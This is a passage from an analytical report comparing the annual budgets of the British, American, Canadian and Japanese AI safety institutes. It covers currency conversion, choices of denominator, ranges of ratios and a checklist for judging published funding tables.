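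| AI Biosecurity Lab | Included in OpenAI's £100 million | Up to £200 million, including access and support | Not specified; "trusted access" to some models |

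## Converting to one currency and presenting the result as a range

AISI's £60 million for 2026–27 and CAISI's $10 million for fiscal 2026 each cover one year and one institute. Anyone comparing them still has to choose an exchange rate, decide whether to divide the figures by something such as GDP, and estimate how much the result could vary.

### Market rates and purchasing power

A market exchange rate is the price at which people trade one currency for another. Hürriyet Daily News converted AISI's additional £120 million to $161 million in October 2026, which implies about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million.

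Purchasing power parity (PPP) is a conversion rate that statisticians calculate by comparing what a large basket of goods and services costs in each country. The OECD's rate for the whole British economy has been about £0.68 to the dollar in recent years, so £0.68 buys in Britain roughly what $1 buys in the United States. Dividing £60 million by 0.68 gives $88 million, about 10% more than at the market rate.

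The size of that gap depends on the date, because currencies move much faster than prices do:

| Rate used | Dollars per pound | £60 million in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Record low, September 2022 | About 1.03 | $62 million |
| Mid-January 2025 | About 1.22 | $73 million |
| Start of July 2025 | About 1.37 | $82 million |
| October 2026 | About 1.34 | $80 million |
| PPP | About 1.47 | $88 million |

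Changes in the exchange rate alone would have added $9 million to the dollar value of AISI's budget between January and July 2025. That increase is nearly as large as CAISI's whole budget.

For money already spent, the average exchange rate over the financial year is better than the rate on any single day. Planned spending has no average rate yet, so the usual choice is a recent rate with its date next to it. A series covering several years needs one rate throughout. The pound averaged about $1.28 in 2024, so converting one year's £60 million budget at that rate and the next year's £60 million at $1.34 would show growth of about 5%, even though the budget in pounds had not changed. Any correction for inflation comes before the conversion, in the national currency.

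### Which rate suits which cost

Established databases use different conversion rates. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) converts military budgets at market rates, arguing that purchasing power parity (PPP) rates mainly reflect civilian goods and are a poor guide to what a government pays for advanced weapons. The OECD uses PPP for research spending. Its *Frascati Manual* treats the whole-economy PPP rate as a stand-in because there is no regular set of international prices for research itself.

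Market rates suit some of an AI safety institute's costs, and PPP suits others. Cloud companies and AI developers often set their prices in dollars, so market rates suit computing and model use. If the pound falls from $1.37 to $1.22, a British institute's budget for American cloud services buys 11% less. Market rates also suit the salaries of researchers who could work in either country, because AISI has to compete with offers from American companies. PPP is better for policy staff, administrators and offices, whose costs follow local prices. Even for these, it probably overstates slightly what AISI's money can buy, because the rate is a national average and London is expensive.

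A compiler could convert each part of the budget separately. If, for illustration, half of AISI's money went on things with international prices, the result would be $40 million at the market rate plus $44 million at PPP, or $84 million. But AISI doesn't publish such a breakdown, so it is more honest to give a range of $80–88 million and use the market rate for the main figure. The market rate fits better because testing money probably goes mostly on specialists and computing, which have international prices, and any reader can check it. The OECD also warns against strict rankings based on PPP, because small differences may be statistical noise.

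The choice of exchange rate hardly matters for Britain, but it can change where Japan ranks. In 2024 the yen averaged about 151 to the dollar, while the PPP rate was roughly 95. An institute with ¥1 billion a year (an invented figure, since Japan's institute publishes none) would have $6.6 million at the market rate, well behind CAISI, and $10.5 million at PPP, slightly ahead of it.

### What to divide by

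Many comparisons also adjust for the size of the country. The table below uses IMF estimates of GDP for 2025, recent population figures, and private AI investment in 2024 from Stanford University's AI Index. The Canadian entry is the C$10 million yearly average, converted at $0.72.

| Measure | AISI | CAISI | Canada's institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cash | $80 million | $10 million | $7 million |
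| Per $1 million of GDP | $20 | $0.33 | $3.20 |
| Per resident | $1.16 | $0.03 | $0.17 |
| Per $1,000 of private AI investment | $18 | $0.09 | $2.50 |

The US ranks second in cash but last on every ratio. Canada's institute has less money than CAISI but about ten times as much relative to the size of its economy. Even if the $55 million for all of NIST's AI work were counted, the US figure would still be low, at $1.80 per $1 million of GDP.

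Dividing an institute's budget by GDP measures how much effort a country is making, but it is a poor measure of what the institute can do. Testing a model costs a small country about as much as a large one, so the small country must spend a higher share of its GDP to run the same tests. Dividing by population shows the contribution per resident, and it ranks countries of similar wealth in much the same order as dividing by GDP.

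Dividing a budget by private AI investment is the right way to measure whether public testing is keeping pace with the industry, which was the Center for AI Policy's concern in 2024. But investment can vary a great deal from year to year. If American companies raised twice as much next year, CAISI's ratio would halve even if its budget stayed the same. The ratios above also divide later budgets by 2024 investment, which probably makes CAISI's ratio look better than it is.

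Dividing each institute's budget by the number of leading developers based in its country gives a result that depends on how Google DeepMind is classified, because the company has its headquarters in London and an American owner. If it counts as British, the UK has at least one leading developer and AISI has up to $80 million for each. If it counts as American, the UK may have none, in which case the budget per developer can't be calculated. A more basic problem is that AISI also tests American models. For comparing workloads, the number of models each institute tests would be a better denominator, and if the two institutes tested the same number, the ratio would again be eight to one.

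Total government spending is another possible denominator. IFP estimates that the US would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it spent the same share of its government budget on testing as the UK does. A rough check gives a much lower figure. British public spending is about £1.35 trillion a year and US federal spending about $7 trillion, so £60–66 million for AISI scales up to $310–340 million. A result near $850 million would follow from a British total of around £500–550 billion, which is about what departments spend on day-to-day running. That total leaves out most pensions and benefits, while the US total includes both. Whatever the explanation, the choice of denominator can change the estimate by more than a factor of two, so it needs to appear next to the result.

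Another ratio, based on IFP's cost estimates, compares an institute's budget with what its job would cost. The think tank estimates that a limited version of CAISI, with basic tests and little outside engagement, would cost $26 million a year, and a fully equipped one $84 million. CAISI's $10 million is 38% of the first figure and 12% of the second, while AISI's $80 million would nearly pay for the full version. This ratio comes closest to answering most legislators' question of whether the money is enough, although the cost estimates come from an advocate.

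### The British and American figures for 2026

On core scope, the answer depends mostly on whether the American figure includes borrowed money:

| AISI | CAISI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| £60 million at the market rate | $10 million | 8.0 to 1 |
| £60 million at the market rate | $15 million, with the loan | 5.4 to 1 |
| £60 million at PPP | $10 million | 8.8 to 1 |
| £64.5 million, matched to the US fiscal year | $10 million | 8.6 to 1 |
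| £45 million, without grants | $15 million, with the loan | 4.0 to 1 |

The £64.5 million is half of AISI's revised £69.0 million for 2025–26 plus half of its £60 million for 2026–27. The last row is deliberately unfavourable to the UK because it assumes that AISI pays out all £15 million of its outside grants in one year and that CAISI pays out no grants.

AISI therefore has between four and nine times as much cash as CAISI. The best single figure, for public money approved or planned for the year, is eight times. Even counting the loan, the two would be level only if AISI had about £11 million, less than a fifth of the amount planned.

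A third ratio in circulation, about 1.5 to 1, compares AISI's $80 million with NIST's $55 million for AI. It mixes core and wide scope, because the British figure covers only AISI while the American figure covers all of NIST's AI work.

A wide British figure would have to include similar work elsewhere, most obviously in the National Measurement System, which pays for the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's nearest counterpart to NIST. DSIT planned £131 million for the system in 2026–27 but did not say how much of it was for AI. At NIST, AI receives $56 million of the $843.9 million in laboratory funding that Gates and Szakal list, or 6.6%. The same share of £131 million would be about £9 million, or $12 million. Adding that raises the British total to $92 million and the ratio to about 1.7 to 1.

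The real figure is probably higher, since it should also include UKRI-funded university research on AI testing and any government work on AI standards outside AISI. Strictly, a wide scope covers the host body's spending, but AISI's host since the break-up of DSIT is the Cabinet Office, which has no measurement laboratories. For this comparison it makes more sense to count spending on the relevant work, whichever public body funds it.

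This total should exclude the £295 million that HM Treasury announced for biosecurity and cyber programmes in the October 2026 package, because most of that money is for using AI to defend other things. Adding it would bring the British figure to about $475 million. Including British cyber defence would also mean adding at least NIST's separate cybersecurity programme to the American side, since the $55 million leaves it out.

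The wide American figure is also uncertain. In fiscal 2025, NIST had $51.0 million for AI but committed only $38.2 million of it to salaries, contracts and grants. For fiscal 2026 it expected to commit $70.0 million, although Congress had provided $56.0 million. Most of the difference is probably money left over from the year before. AISI's $80 million would be 1.1 to 2.1 times as large as the American figure, depending on which of these sums a compiler picked.

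These commitments, which US budget documents call obligations, are closer to actual spending than an appropriation is. They cover all of NIST's AI work, so we can't tell from them how much CAISI committed. If the centre had committed its money at the same rate as NIST's whole AI line in fiscal 2025, it would have committed about $7.5 million of its $10 million. AISI's planned spending is nearly 11 times that amount, but this ratio compares a plan with an estimate of money already committed.

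### When Congress passes the next budget

As of early December 2026 there is no newer appropriation to use, so $10 million a year remains the working figure for CAISI.

The ratio for fiscal 2027 could be well outside the current range. If AISI's additional £120 million starts in April 2027 and lasts two or three years, the institute will have £80–90 million, or $107–121 million, over the twelve months of the US fiscal year. If US funding stays at $10 million, the ratio will be 11 or 12 to 1. If Congress approves the full $27 million that the White House requested, the ratio will be between 4 and 4.5 to 1. A table published before Congress decides can show both cases, marked as forecasts.

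### A model table

The table below adds Canada's institute, whose funding is a five-year pledge, and Japan's, which has no published budget. A confidence grade of "high" requires official figures for what the institute itself spent in the year. "Medium" means the figure comes from an official plan or spending limit for that institute and year. "Low" means the annual figure depends on an average or another assumption.

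| | AISI | CAISI | Canada's institute | Japan's institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cash | £60 million | Up to $10 million | C$10 million | Not found |
| In US dollars | $80–88 million | Up to $10 million | $7–8 million | Not found |
| Period | 2026–27 | Fiscal 2026 | Average, 2024–25 to 2028–29 | None |
| Stage | Planned allocation | Limit set alongside an appropriation | Pledge | None |
| Scope | Core; may include grants | Core; leaves out the loan | Core; about half is grants | None |
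| FTE | Not published; about 200 people | Not published; probably a few dozen people | Not found | Not published; about 30 people, some part-time |
| In-kind support | Share of national supercomputers; early model access | Early model access; jointly developed benchmark | Not found | Joint studies with research bodies, value unknown |
| Source | DSIT, October 2025 | Federal Budget IQ, quoting Congress | Government of Canada, November 2024 | Japan AI Safety Institute, March 2026 |
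| Confidence | Medium | Medium | Low | No figure to grade |

No institute is rated "high", because none of the four has a separate published figure for actual spending. The dollar ranges reflect only the choice between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity (PPP). For Canada, the PPP rate is roughly C$1.2 to the US dollar.

The benchmark in CAISI's column is an example of support that doesn't appear in a budget. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with the centre. The questions test how much AI models help people with chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Experts wrote the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, and Scale tested about 30 leading models on them.

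Neither partner has published a value for this work, so the table can only mention it. The partners signed their agreement in February 2025, so the work spans more than one fiscal year, and assigning all of it to fiscal 2026 would be wrong even with a published value.

### Which statements survive

A range shows which claims hold under every reasonable choice and which depend on a particular choice. The safest claim is that AISI has several times as much cash as CAISI. Exchange rates, the loan, grants and mismatched financial years all change the ratio, but none of them brings it close to one. AISI also has about eleven times as much as Canada's institute at market rates and about ten times as much at PPP.

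Other statements need more care:

| Statement | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "AISI has exactly eight times CAISI's budget." | Only at about $1.34 to the pound and without the loan |
| "CAISI has more money than Canada's institute." | Likely for fiscal 2026, but not certain |
| "Britain spends more than the US on AI testing and measurement as a whole." | Unknown |
| "AISI can run eight times as many tests." | Does not follow |
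| "Japan spends the least." | Unknown |

The US and Canadian budgets are closer than they look, because CAISI's $10 million is an upper limit and Canada's C$10 million is an average. If Canada's institute carried unspent money into later years and had C$11.5 million a year, as in the earlier example, its budget would be $9.6 million at PPP. Without Canada's grants to outside researchers, though, CAISI's budget would be roughly three times as large as Canada's.

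The figures now available are not enough to settle the claim about total national spending. The British total excludes the AI share of several research budgets, and the American total leaves out whatever the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies spend on testing models. The claim about the number of tests fails because cash budgets leave out free computing time and borrowed staff.

### Judging somebody else's table

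A reader can check a published comparison without rebuilding it. The following questions catch the largest errors first:

1. **Does every entry cover one year?** If some are totals, divide them by their stated periods and see whether the order changes.
2. **Are all the entries at the same stage?** A column that mixes pledges with appropriations favours governments that announce a lot.
3. **Does each entry count the same kind of work?** Look for a host body's name, such as NIST or the EU AI Office, where the institute's should be.
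4. **What happened to the missing figures?** A zero without a source is a warning sign.
5. **Is free support separate from cash?** If one total combines them, look for the cash figure in the original announcement.
6. **What exchange rate did the author use, and from what date?** Convert one entry back to its original currency as a test.
7. **Does the denominator fit the claim?** Spending per $1 million of GDP measures effort, so it can't show which institute tests more models.
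8. **Does the ranking survive a hostile test?** Give the leader its lowest reasonable figure and the runner-up its highest. If they change places, the table supports a tie at most.

ABC News wrote that the American centre's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. This comparison does well on this list because both figures are annual, both cover the institute alone, and the ratio passes the hostile test as a claim that AISI is much better funded. But ABC News wrote that the centre "is allocated" the money, when Congress set $10 million as the most it could receive, and gave neither the British sum nor the exchange rate. To reuse the ratio, a reader would have to find £60 million in DSIT's research plan and convert it again.
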